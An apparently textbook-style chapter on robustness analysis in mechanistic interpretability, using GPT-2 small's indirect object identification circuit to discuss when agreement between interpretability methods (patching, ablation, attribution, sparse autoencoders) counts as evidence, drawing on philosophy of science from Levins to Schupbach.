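# Robustness analysis and triangulation across interpretability methods

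## Interpretability findings and the idea of robustness analysis

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets the weights, so nobody designs the procedure that the trained network carries out, and nobody has a description of it. Researchers look for that procedure with tools they build. Their findings are claims that some part of the network represents something or causes some behaviour.

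Each interpretability tool has settings, and a finding can depend as much on the settings as on the network. To distinguish the two influences, a researcher can use robustness analysis, which means testing a result with several partly independent methods, recording where it holds, and explaining where it fails. The biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt developed the idea decades ago for quite different sciences. Interpretability researchers have been slow to adopt it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), they frequently publish explanations without measuring how stable or uncertain those explanations are.

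### One task in one small model

Many researchers test their methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next token is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. A simple way to solve it is to list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

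GPT-2 small does the task well, though how well depends on the scoring. Across 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. Yet the correct name received only 49% of the total probability on average, because the model also gives some probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The lower figure could come from a stricter test, such as requiring the correct name to outscore every other token rather than just the other name, or from different prompts.

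GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). At every token position, the network keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Each head and MLP reads from this list and adds its output back into it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs transform the information at a single position. The numbers computed at any point in this process are called activations. Because the components add their outputs together, an analyst can ask what a single head contributed to the choice of "Mary".

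### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to studying features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction, a vector φ, and the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the activation h contains it. If GPT-2 small had a feature for "this name has occurred before", φ·h should be large at the second "John", and adding φ to the activation at another name should make the network treat that name as a repeat.

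Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for an internal pattern and sometimes for the property of the input that the pattern represents. The distinction matters for testing because researchers can find a real pattern but be wrong about which property it represents. From here on, "feature" means the internal pattern.

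The usual tool for finding candidate features is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network, which the researcher trains on activations collected from the model while the model itself stays fixed. Its encoder multiplies an activation h by a matrix and adds a constant, giving one number for each entry in a dictionary several times longer than h. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by the vector that belongs to its entry and adds up the results. In symbols:

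z = σ(W_in h + b_in),  ĥ = W_out z

Here σ includes the sparsity rule, z holds the numbers left after that rule is applied, and ĥ is the reconstruction of the original activation h. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between h and ĥ. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its column of W_out is the direction of a candidate feature.

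Sparse autoencoders differ in how they enforce sparsity. The original design adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z and λ is a constant chosen by the researcher. This penalty removes small entries but also shrinks large ones that should stay large. Top-k autoencoders avoid the shrinkage by keeping only the k largest entries. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent during training.

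The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and has no term for what those latents mean. A researcher interprets a latent afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they share. A different sparsity rule, dictionary size or random starting point may therefore yield different candidate features from the same activations.

### Patching, ablation and attribution

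To find out whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers interfere with it. In activation patching they first run the network on the original sentence and record a score, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They run it again on a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and store the output of the head under study. Then they repeat the original run with that one output swapped for the stored one and let everything downstream recompute. The head's effect is the drop in the score:

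effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

If the score fell from 3.5 to 2.0, to take invented numbers, the effect would be 1.5.

The crudest way to ablate a component, or remove its contribution, is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and they found the results noisy in practice. They instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of sentences, which removes only what varies across the set. In the ordinary task sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

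Interventions take a lot of compute because each needs its own run of the network. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, so patching them one at a time takes tens of thousands of runs. Attribution methods estimate the effects with less compute. One of them, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in a connection's activation between the two sentences by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a tiny change in that activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score all the connections. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be badly off where the score does not change in proportion to the activation. Other attribution methods apply similar calculations to the input. When the input is an image, the result is a saliency map, which shows which pixels influenced the output.

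### From the model to a published circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces some behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main steps involve three of these classes. Duplicate token heads respond at the second "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, which is "Mary".

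Wang and colleagues made many decisions in producing this diagram from the model. They defined the behaviour with 15 sentence templates and single-token names. They mostly measured the logit difference between the two names, though they could have used the probability of the correct name. They intervened on attention heads but not on MLPs, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task. They also counted a head separately at each token position, which makes the result look more compact, since the 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1% of its head-position pairs.

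Wang and colleagues also chose where to draw the circuit's boundary. When they ablated the name movers, other heads took over the copying. They included the eight of these with the largest direct effect as "backup" name movers. Including four or twelve instead would have given a circuit of 22 or 30 heads.

Another competent researcher could have decided differently at nearly every point, though none of these decisions is careless and the paper gives reasons for several of them. Mahale took seven such choices for the same task, allowed only options that already appear in published implementations, and ended up with 18,480 different planned analyses.

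### Levins and the robust theorem

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) addresses a similar difficulty with mathematical models. A faithful model of several species evolving together in a changing environment might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured quantities. Nobody could solve such a model or make sense of its solution, so biologists had to simplify, and every simplification misrepresents the biology in some way. Map readers know that distances on a map mean something and colours do not, but mathematical models have no such shared convention, so a conclusion may come from the biology or from an assumption made to simplify the algebra.

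Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a conclusion that follows from all of them a "robust theorem". His example was the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Three models support it. The first allows only two kinds of environment and gives every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. The second allows a continuous range of environments and curves of any shape, as long as the area under the curve stays constant. Both ignore genetics and calculate only what would be best for the population. The third includes a single gene with two variants and derives the outcome from the rules of inheritance.

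Levins meant this when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", where the lies are the simplifications. If a theorem follows from a shared biological assumption combined with any one of three sets of simplifications, then it does not need any particular set, and it becomes more plausible that the theorem results from the shared assumption. The theorem may still be false, since all three sets of simplifications may be false, and critics have pressed that objection.

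Levins also gave an example of a theorem that fails the test, the claim that a high rate of natural increase leads to a smaller average population. It follows, he wrote, from the logistic equation, a standard model of growth towards a ceiling K:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population and r the rate of increase. The same result appears in a model of many predators and prey that has no ceiling K. Levins was not persuaded by the agreement. In both models a high r speeds up population crashes as well as growth, a side effect that nobody had intended in defining r. And a term −px for losses to outside predators can reverse the result: with K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Two models had agreed because they shared a quirk.

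### Wimsatt's four steps

Levins wrote about models. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurement, perception and experiment. Seeing a table and touching it are two ways of detecting one object; two laboratory procedures may produce the same phenomenon, and two psychological tests may rank people alike on one trait. Wimsatt saw a common procedure in all of these, with four steps:

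1. Take several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Determine the range of methods over which it stays the same, and the conditions on which this depends.
4. Analyse and explain the cases in which it does not.

Wimsatt's argument for the procedure starts from the fact that every step of reasoning can go wrong. A chain of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, is correct only about 60% of the time. If three such chains fail independently of each other, all three will fail only about 6% of the time. Wimsatt asked for "at least partial independence" and warned that wrongly assuming it leads to illusory robustness. According to *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022), Wimsatt tied robustness closely to reliability, whereas Levins had been cautious about how much one can learn from it.

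Wimsatt illustrated the fourth step, which is easy to neglect, with spacecraft pictures of Mars. Software combined many exposures to cancel out random noise and bring out the planet's fixed features. It also removed Mars's moon Deimos, which appeared in a different place in each exposure. Deimos was real even though it had failed a test of invariance. Because the scientists knew it was there, they could trace the failure to its motion and adjust the software to restore it.

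In GPT-2 small, the first step might be to study the same attention head with a patching experiment, an ablation and a gradient-based attribution. The second would be to check whether all three methods rank the head as important for producing "Mary". The third would be to vary the templates, the reference sentences and the score, and the fourth would be to look for the reason when one method drops the head from the circuit.

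### Three meanings of "robust"

The word "robustness" is so widely used that Thomas Nickles calls it a buzzword in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), which reprints Wimsatt's essay. Soler reserves the word for a result that remains invariant under several derivations that are at least partly independent, and uses "solidity" for anything looser. In AI research, "robustness" has two further meanings that can cause confusion, and the experiments of Wang and colleagues illustrate both.

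"Robust" most often describes a model whose behaviour withstands changes to its input. GPT-2 small is not very robust in this sense. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the insertion. Adding a sentence about John instead did not cause a similar increase in errors.

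"Robustness" can also describe a mechanism that keeps working when parts of the network are removed. GPT-2 small is more robust in this sense. Ablating all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

Robustness analysis tests whether a finding survives changes in the analysis, and "robust" has only that meaning from here on. Barez and colleagues call this property stability, and say a finding should survive changes such as different random seeds, slightly different settings and paraphrases of the prompt. A finding can have this property without the other two being present. For example, a researcher might firmly establish, by many methods, that a model's behaviour is fragile. A durable mechanism can also make findings about it less stable. Because of the backup heads, ablating the name movers as a group produces only a 5% drop,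 while patching the direct path from one of them to the output produces a large drop. Anyone who ran only the ablation might conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

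## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Suppose that patching, ablation and gradient-based attribution do all agree that one head in GPT-2 small helps to produce "Mary". Most researchers would trust the claim about that head more than if only one method had picked it out. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several methods agree that the claim is true.
2. If the claim were false, the methods would be unlikely to agree.
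3. The claim is therefore probably true.

Philosophers call this a no-miracles argument, and their usual example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist. Perrin compared thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, and found that they agreed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that such agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms" (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*).

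The results show whether methods agree. It is much harder to know how likely the methods were to agree on something false, because that depends on how each one fails and whether their errors are correlated.

### The arithmetic of agreement

An invented example shows how much depends on this. A researcher gives a claim a probability of 0.2 before testing it. Each available method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one positive result, Bayes' theorem gives

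P(claim | positive) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40

The likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.3 or about 2.7, measures the strength of the evidence. If the methods err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three positive results have a combined ratio of about 19, which raises the probability to 0.83.

Now suppose that the methods share an artefact, a flaw that can produce a positive result when the claim is false. The artefact is present with probability 0.2, in which case every method gives a positive result for a false claim. When it is absent, each method independently gives a positive result for a false claim with probability 0.125. Each method's overall false positive rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so testing the methods one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the chance that three methods all support a false claim has risen from 0.027 to about 0.20,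 and the probability that a claim is true after three positive results is now only 0.39.

| Positive results, with no negative ones | Probability if the methods err independently | Probability if they share the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.12 |

The last column falls because the more methods agree, the more likely it is that the artefact explains their agreement. Each method misses a true claim one time in five, so ten methods would all detect a true claim only about 11% of the time, whereas the artefact makes them unanimous whenever it is present. The size of the fall depends on whether misses remain independent, as assumed here. If the artefact also forces positive results for true claims, while each method's overall detection rate stays at 0.8, the probability that the claim is true is 0.40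 after three positives and 0.23 after ten. In both versions, adding methods after the second does not make the claim more probable.

### Agreement from a shared error

Wimsatt called this kind of agreement pseudo-robustness and took an example from evolutionary biology. Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because it benefits the groups whose members carry it, even if it harms the individual. Nearly all mathematical models of the process implied that it would matter only in rare conditions. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. In many of them, for instance, migrants from all the groups enter a single pool, which simplifies the mathematics, and new groups form by random draws from it. This mixing removes most of the differences between groups, which group selection requires, so the assumption helped produce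 the result on which the models agreed. In Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection had large effects.

Wimsatt had a general reason to expect such cases. Scientists simplify problems with heuristics, which usually work but fail in systematic ways. Two people who use the same heuristic will therefore tend to make the same errors, even if they work independently.

Experiments can share errors too. Stegenga and Menon describe the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists in the 1950s and 1960s thought they had discovered inside bacteria. One of them, Fitz-James, preserved the cells with several chemical treatments, saw mesosomes under both electron and light microscopes, and reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists then purified mesosomes and tested them. Most scientists now think that mesosomes are artefacts. The evidence had relied on a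 shared technique for preparing the samples, so using different microscopes did not protect against an error made during preparation.

A claim can be true even if the methods supporting it share a weakness. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six analyses used material purified in the same way, and that the chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein, which might have been the real cause. The agreement between the analyses was therefore weak evidence, but the conclusion is now widely accepted.

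A shared assumption weakens the evidence from agreement between methods only if it has a real chance of being wrong. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but Stegenga and Menon don't consider this a problem, because wave optics is about as certain as anything in physics.

### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Many interpretability methods rest on assumptions that researchers know to be false, such as treating a nonlinear network as approximately linear. Levins's population models had the same problem, and it was the starting point for the main criticism of his robustness analysis. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) distinguished three situations in which every model in a set implies the same theorem. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, the theorem must be true. If the scientist knows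 that all of them are false, their agreement does not show that the theorem is true, since false premises can lead to false conclusions. The same holds if the scientist does not know whether any of them is true. Biologists need robustness analysis in the last two situations, where it seems to fail.

Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins was offering a way to confirm statements without observing anything. They pointed out that his models could not be independent, because his method requires them to share a biological assumption.

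Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model can be false as a whole and still have a true part. Call the shared biological core C, the differing simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on, and the result R. If C with V₁ implies R, and C with V₂ implies R, then R follows from C together with either simplification:

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ ...) implies R

If the list of simplifications covers every possibility, one of them must hold, so C implies R by itself. Levins accepted that real lists are incomplete, but thought confidence should grow as they cover more of the plausible alternatives. He also denied that he had dispensed with observation, since scientists rely on it when they choose C and when they test the predictions that follow.

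This answers the logical objection, but the agreement supports only "if C, then R", which is narrower than "R is true" because C needs evidence of its own. The reply also depends on the simplifications differing between models. In the group-selection models, the common pool recurred from model to model, so it had in effect moved from the V's into C, though no one had decided to put it there.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, worked this out for models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, with N prey and P predators,

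dN/dt = rN − aNP,  dP/dt = baNP − mP

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture and b the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Over time the predators average r/a and the prey m/(ab), so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. The ratio falls, which means that the pesticide helps the prey relative to the predators. Adding a ceiling K on the prey population destroys the endless oscillations of the first model, but the ratio becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), which still falls. The result also survives in a third model, whose predators can eat only so much.

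Weisberg then looked for the structure responsible. In all these models the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. His robust theorem is that if this structure exists, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Applying the theorem to a real lake still requires showing that the lake has this structure and that nothing else overrides it.

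On Weisberg's account, agreement between models identifies the theorem as a hypothesis worth believing but does not itself confirm it. The confirmation comes from the earlier success of such equations in describing real populations, which he called low-level confirmation. This account avoids Orzack and Sober's charge, but it gives agreement a smaller role than many people who rely on it have in mind.

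### Scales and models

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why the no-miracles argument seems stronger for measurements than for models. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. A population of fish does not cause the output of an equation about fish, so even if models with different false assumptions all reach the same true conclusion, its truth does not explain their agreement. To explain the agreement that way, one needs a separate reason to think the models are good enough for the purpose.

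The results of interpretability methods depend partly on the network and partly on the form the method imposes. Activation patching changes the network and records what happens, so the mechanism helps cause the result, much as a person's weight helps cause the reading on a scale. A sparse autoencoder's output also depends causally on the network's activations, but the autoencoder can only describe them as sparse sums of directions. Two autoencoders will always agree on that form, so their agreement is no evidence that the activations have it. Agreement on which directions appear could still be informative, since the design does not fix them in advance.

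Even when methods are in causal contact with the network, their agreement may not support the claim being tested. Harris quotes Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's warning that instruments can agree because they all accurately measure something other than what they are supposed to measure. Several good scales will agree on the weight of a person in a heavy coat, but that weight includes the coat. Likewise, several methods may correctly detect that a component responds to repeated words when the published claim is that it responds to repeated names.

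### What independence requires

Researchers often argue that their methods are independent because they use different equipment or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and show that it does not guarantee that two pieces of evidence together support a conclusion more strongly than either does alone. In their example, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.33. This happens because of how the two traits are distributed among the suspects,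 not because of anything the hair and blood analyses have in common.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common. Their point is that independence has to be relative to the hypothesis. The condition they propose is that each result supports the hypothesis H by itself and that

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

with the same equation holding if H is false. Under this condition two results always support H more than either does alone. The first version of the invented example satisfies it, and the shared artefact breaks it on the side where the claim is false. Scientists are rarely in a position to know that the condition holds, however, and it guarantees only some increase in probability, which may fall well short of what the word "miracle" suggests.

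Models almost never meet such a condition. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argued in 2010 that economic models with different simplifications could count as independent in roughly this way. Harris replied that models built around the same core cannot. If one model yields a result, another with the same core is more likely to yield it too, even when we already know that the result is true of the world. The scales are different because once we know a person's weight, an accurate reading from one scale doesn't change what we should expect the next to show.

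### Ruling out the rival explanation

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for, and uses the discovery of Brownian motion as an example. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. He first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. The motion could still have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so Brown tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that the motion comes from inside the liquid.

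Brown's experiments used the same liquid and much the same apparatus, so a flaw in one would probably have been a flaw in the next. Yet each was valuable because it changed the one thing that a rival explanation depended on. This leads to Schupbach's criterion, which is that a new method strengthens the case when the claim makes a positive result very likely and some surviving rival explanation of the earlier results makes it very unlikely.

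He also shows what determines the size of the gain. Let h be the prior probability of the claim multiplied by the probability of the earlier results if it is true. Let h′ be the same product for the rival, and c for all other explanations together. If the new result eliminates the rival and is what the claim predicted, the probability of the claim increases by a factor of at least about

(h + h′ + c) / (h + c)

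So eliminating a rival raises the probability of the claim most when the rival was plausible to begin with and explained the earlier results well. In the example with the artefact, h is 0.102 after three positive results. The rival is that the claim is false and the artefact is present, and its h′ is 0.160. Separate errors by all three methods contribute only 0.001. Eliminating the rival would multiply the probability of the claim by about 2.5, from 0.39 to 0.99.

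Real tests are seldom so decisive. Suppose instead that a fourth method detects true claims at the usual rate of 0.8 but is immune to the artefact, and gives a positive result on a false claim with probability 0.125. A positive result from this method would raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.39 to 0.80, whereas one from a method that shares the artefact would lower it to 0.34, even though all four methods agree in both cases.

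Schupbach thought that his account applied to models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, disputes this for models that make incompatible assumptions about the same system, and uses two imaginary rooms of witnesses to show why. In Room A, an investigator knows that exactly one person saw a murder, but not which one. Everyone names the same suspect, with no sign of collusion. This is good evidence, because the real witness must have named that suspect. But Schupbach's account can't accommodate this evidence, because the explanation it needs is that everyone in the room is a reliable witness, which the investigator knows is false. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence.

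Whether agreement between ablation methods counts as evidence depends on what the researcher already believes. Setting a head's output to zero and setting it to an average are competing ideas of what it means to remove the head. If a researcher is sure that one of them is right but doesn't know which, agreement between them is evidence for the result. Orzack and Sober allowed that agreement proves something only in this situation. A researcher who already believes that the choice cannot affect the result learns nothing by trying both.

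Harris adds that Schupbach's account also fails for someone who doesn't know whether an assumption matters. That seems hasty, because such a person gives some probability to the assumption mattering, and that probability should fall if changing the assumption doesn't change the result.

### One good method or several doubtful ones

The philosopher Robert Hudson rejects the emphasis on agreement altogether. As Stegenga and Menon report, he argued that scientists stopped believing in the mesosome because they came to trust one way of preparing bacteria more than the others, not because different methods agreed. He called this "reliable process reasoning".

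The arithmetic partly supports him. A single method that is positive for 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 19. In the invented example, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.83, the same as three independent weaker methods. Using it also avoids having to show that three methods err independently. If the weaker methods might share the artefact, the single stronger method gives much better evidence.

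It is hard to know that a method is that good. A scale can be checked against known weights, but an interpretability method cannot be checked against a language model's mechanism, because that mechanism is unknown. A method that performs well on small networks built to test it may do worse on a large one. If researchers use only one method, they may also miss its artefacts. The mesosome story has a second reading. Sylvia Culp, whose account Schupbach follows, held that mesosomes were discredited because they appeared with some preparations and not with others, which is a failure of robustness. Both readings could be partly right. Varying the preparation showed that it mattered, and scientists then needed some reason to trust one preparation over another.

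### Shared assumptions in interpretability tools

The three methods at the start of this section are nearly the same, though they look different. Edge attribution patching, the gradient-based method, only approximates patching on the same pairs of sentences. Agreement between the two shows that the approximation was accurate, but it adds no support for the patching result. The ablation and the patching experiment both take their replacement values from sentences with three different names, so an error caused by those sentences could affect all three methods.

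Other tools also overlap, though this isn't obvious from their names. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes. Both methods, like sparse autoencoders, look for a property along a direction. The table lists some common overlaps, each with a rival explanation that the methods would not rule out and a test that could count against it.

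| Shared assumption | Methods that rely on it | Rival explanation they leave standing | A test that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score changes in proportion to the activation | Edge attribution patching and other gradient-based attributions | The score levels off or jumps, so the gradient misstates the effect | Patch the same components directly, including some with low scores |
| One set of corrupted inputs isolates the property | Patching, its gradient estimates and circuit searches run on the same pairs | The component carries something else that differs within each pair | Use pairs that differ only in the property |
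| A property corresponds to a linear direction | Linear probes, steering, sparse autoencoders | The direction is only correlated with a property that the network encodes in another form | Patch the whole activation without choosing a direction |
| The rest of the network behaves normally after an intervention | Zero ablation, mean ablation, patching | Other components compensate, or the altered activation disrupts them | Record how later components change |
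| One score captures the behaviour | Any methods that all use the logit difference | The component lowers the wrong name and does nothing for the right one | Record the two logits separately |
| One sample of text is representative | Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds | The feature is a peculiarity of the sample | Repeat the analysis on text from another source |

To check whether a new method does more than repeat the first, a researcher can write down the most plausible way the first result could be misleading, then ask what the new method would show in that case. If it would still give a positive result, it only repeats the first method for this claim, even if its mathematics and code are different. The answer depends on the claim. For example, retraining a dictionary with a new seed can test whether a latent arose from an accident of training, but not whether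 the network uses linear directions.

A small change to an old method can provide more useful evidence than a new algorithm. Suppose GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the claim is that one head signals at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Patching in the head's output from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" lowers the score. But this sentence changes the name at that position as well as removing the repetition, so the head may only record which name is there. Using a newer algorithm, edge attribution patching, on the same pair of sentences would leave that possibility open. Patching from "When Mary and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to" would test it, because this sentence keeps "John" in place and removes only the repetition. The score should drop again if the head signals repetition, but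 hardly move if it records only the name.

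## Stating the claim and measuring agreement

Suppose the score hardly moves in the last experiment, contrary to the claim. Then the head does not signal repetition, but it still matters for producing "Mary", because the first patch lowered the score. Whether the finding survived depends on which of these two roles the researcher had claimed for the head, and on how small a drop counts as "hardly". A researcher who decides either point after seeing the results can nearly always report success.

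### Kinds of claim and their grain

Most claims about the inside of a network concern location, representation, causal role or algorithm.

| Kind of claim | Example from GPT-2 small | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | This head belongs to the circuit for indirect object identification | Patching the head on new sentences has no effect |
| Representation | The head's output contains a direction for "this name has occurred before" | The direction responds equally to any repeated word |
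| Causal role | The head's output turns later heads away from the repeated name | Removing the output changes the score but leaves their attention as it was |
| Algorithm | The network lists the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the other | The network succeeds where this procedure would fail |

A claim about which heads perform a task can hold while a claim about the algorithm they implement fails. Wang and colleagues described an algorithm that removes repeated names and outputs the one left. When they tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeated both names, this algorithm would have had no name to output, yet the model still usually gave the correct name a higher probability than the other. Their description is therefore incomplete at best, even if they located every head correctly.

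Claims of the same kind also differ in their level of detail. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model is given a sequence of words, followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and has to copy the word that came next the first time. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew three samples of words from each of several frequency ranges and searched for a circuit on each sample, removing a connection whenever doing so barely changed the output.

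In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits from the same frequency range, but all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying belonged to the core shared by every condition. In every model, the circuits' accuracy on another sample's test inputs was within 2% of their accuracy on their own. These results support a claim about what the circuits can do and, for the most part, a claim about which heads do the copying, but not a claim about which edges do.

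Tests of a circuit also differ in granularity. Many researchers check a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the accuracy of the shared core in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher on this test than on one that kept only the selected connections. A high score on the looser test supports the choice of components but provides almost no evidence about the connections between them.

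### Wording and evidence

Researchers often word a claim more strongly than their method allows. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They graded methods and wording on Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung is association, such as a probe's success in reading a property from activations. The middle rung is intervention, which covers patching and ablation. The top rung is the counterfactual, or what would have happened on this particular input if something inside the model had been different. They put words such as "encodes" and "computes" on the top rung, along with the word "the" in "the circuit", because it suggests that there is only one.

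Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded at a higher rung than their method, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. The figure fell to 47% when the researchers stopped counting cases that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb.

Language models did the coding, with human oversight. When seven models graded the same claims with the same instructions, their estimates of the share of overworded claims ranged from 34% to 66%, so "about half" is a rough estimate. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing this estimate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, since many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a property can be decoded.

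The gap still matters for robustness analysis because repeating a method does not support a stronger kind of claim. If five kinds of ablation on the same set of heads all lower the score, together the results support the claim that removing those heads lowers the score. They don't test whether a second set of heads could perform the same function.

### Criteria for agreement

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turned the demand for agreement into explicit conditions. Let z be a case, meaning an input together with the model's output, and let A(z) and B(z) be the explanations that two methods give of it. D measures how far apart two cases are, and d how far apart two explanations are. In slightly simplified notation, their first criterion, explanatory robustness, has two parts:

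d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε

if D(z, z′) > γ, then d(A(z), φ(B(z′))) > η

The first line requires the two methods to explain the same case in nearly the same way. The second requires method A's explanation of one case to differ from method B's explanation of a very different case. Without the second line, two methods that highlight the centre of every picture would pass.

The function φ translates B's output into the form of A's. This is necessary because we can't measure the distance between, for example, a list of edges and a heat map over words without converting one into the other. Schuster and Boge give the example of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features and which an existing method can turn into a heat map. The two methods must also be meant to explain the same thing, because an account of one decision cannot meaningfully agree with an account of the model's general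 behaviour.

Translating results into a common form can create agreement as well as reveal it. Suppose we convert each circuit's edges into a list of the components they touch. Mahale notes that a random draw of more than 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small touches all 156 heads and MLPs. Two random circuits of that size would therefore match perfectly as lists of components, although they would share fewer than 2% of their edges.

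The second criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to one method at a time:

if D(z, z′) < α, then d(A(z), A(z′)) < δ

if D(z, z′) > β, then d(A(z), A(z′)) > δ′

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and dissimilar cases should get different ones. Since a case includes the output, two sentences that differ by one word can be far apart under D if they have opposite answers. Both criteria can also be applied to whole models instead of cases. The randomization tests in the next section apply the second criterion this way, by checking whether dissimilar models get different explanations.

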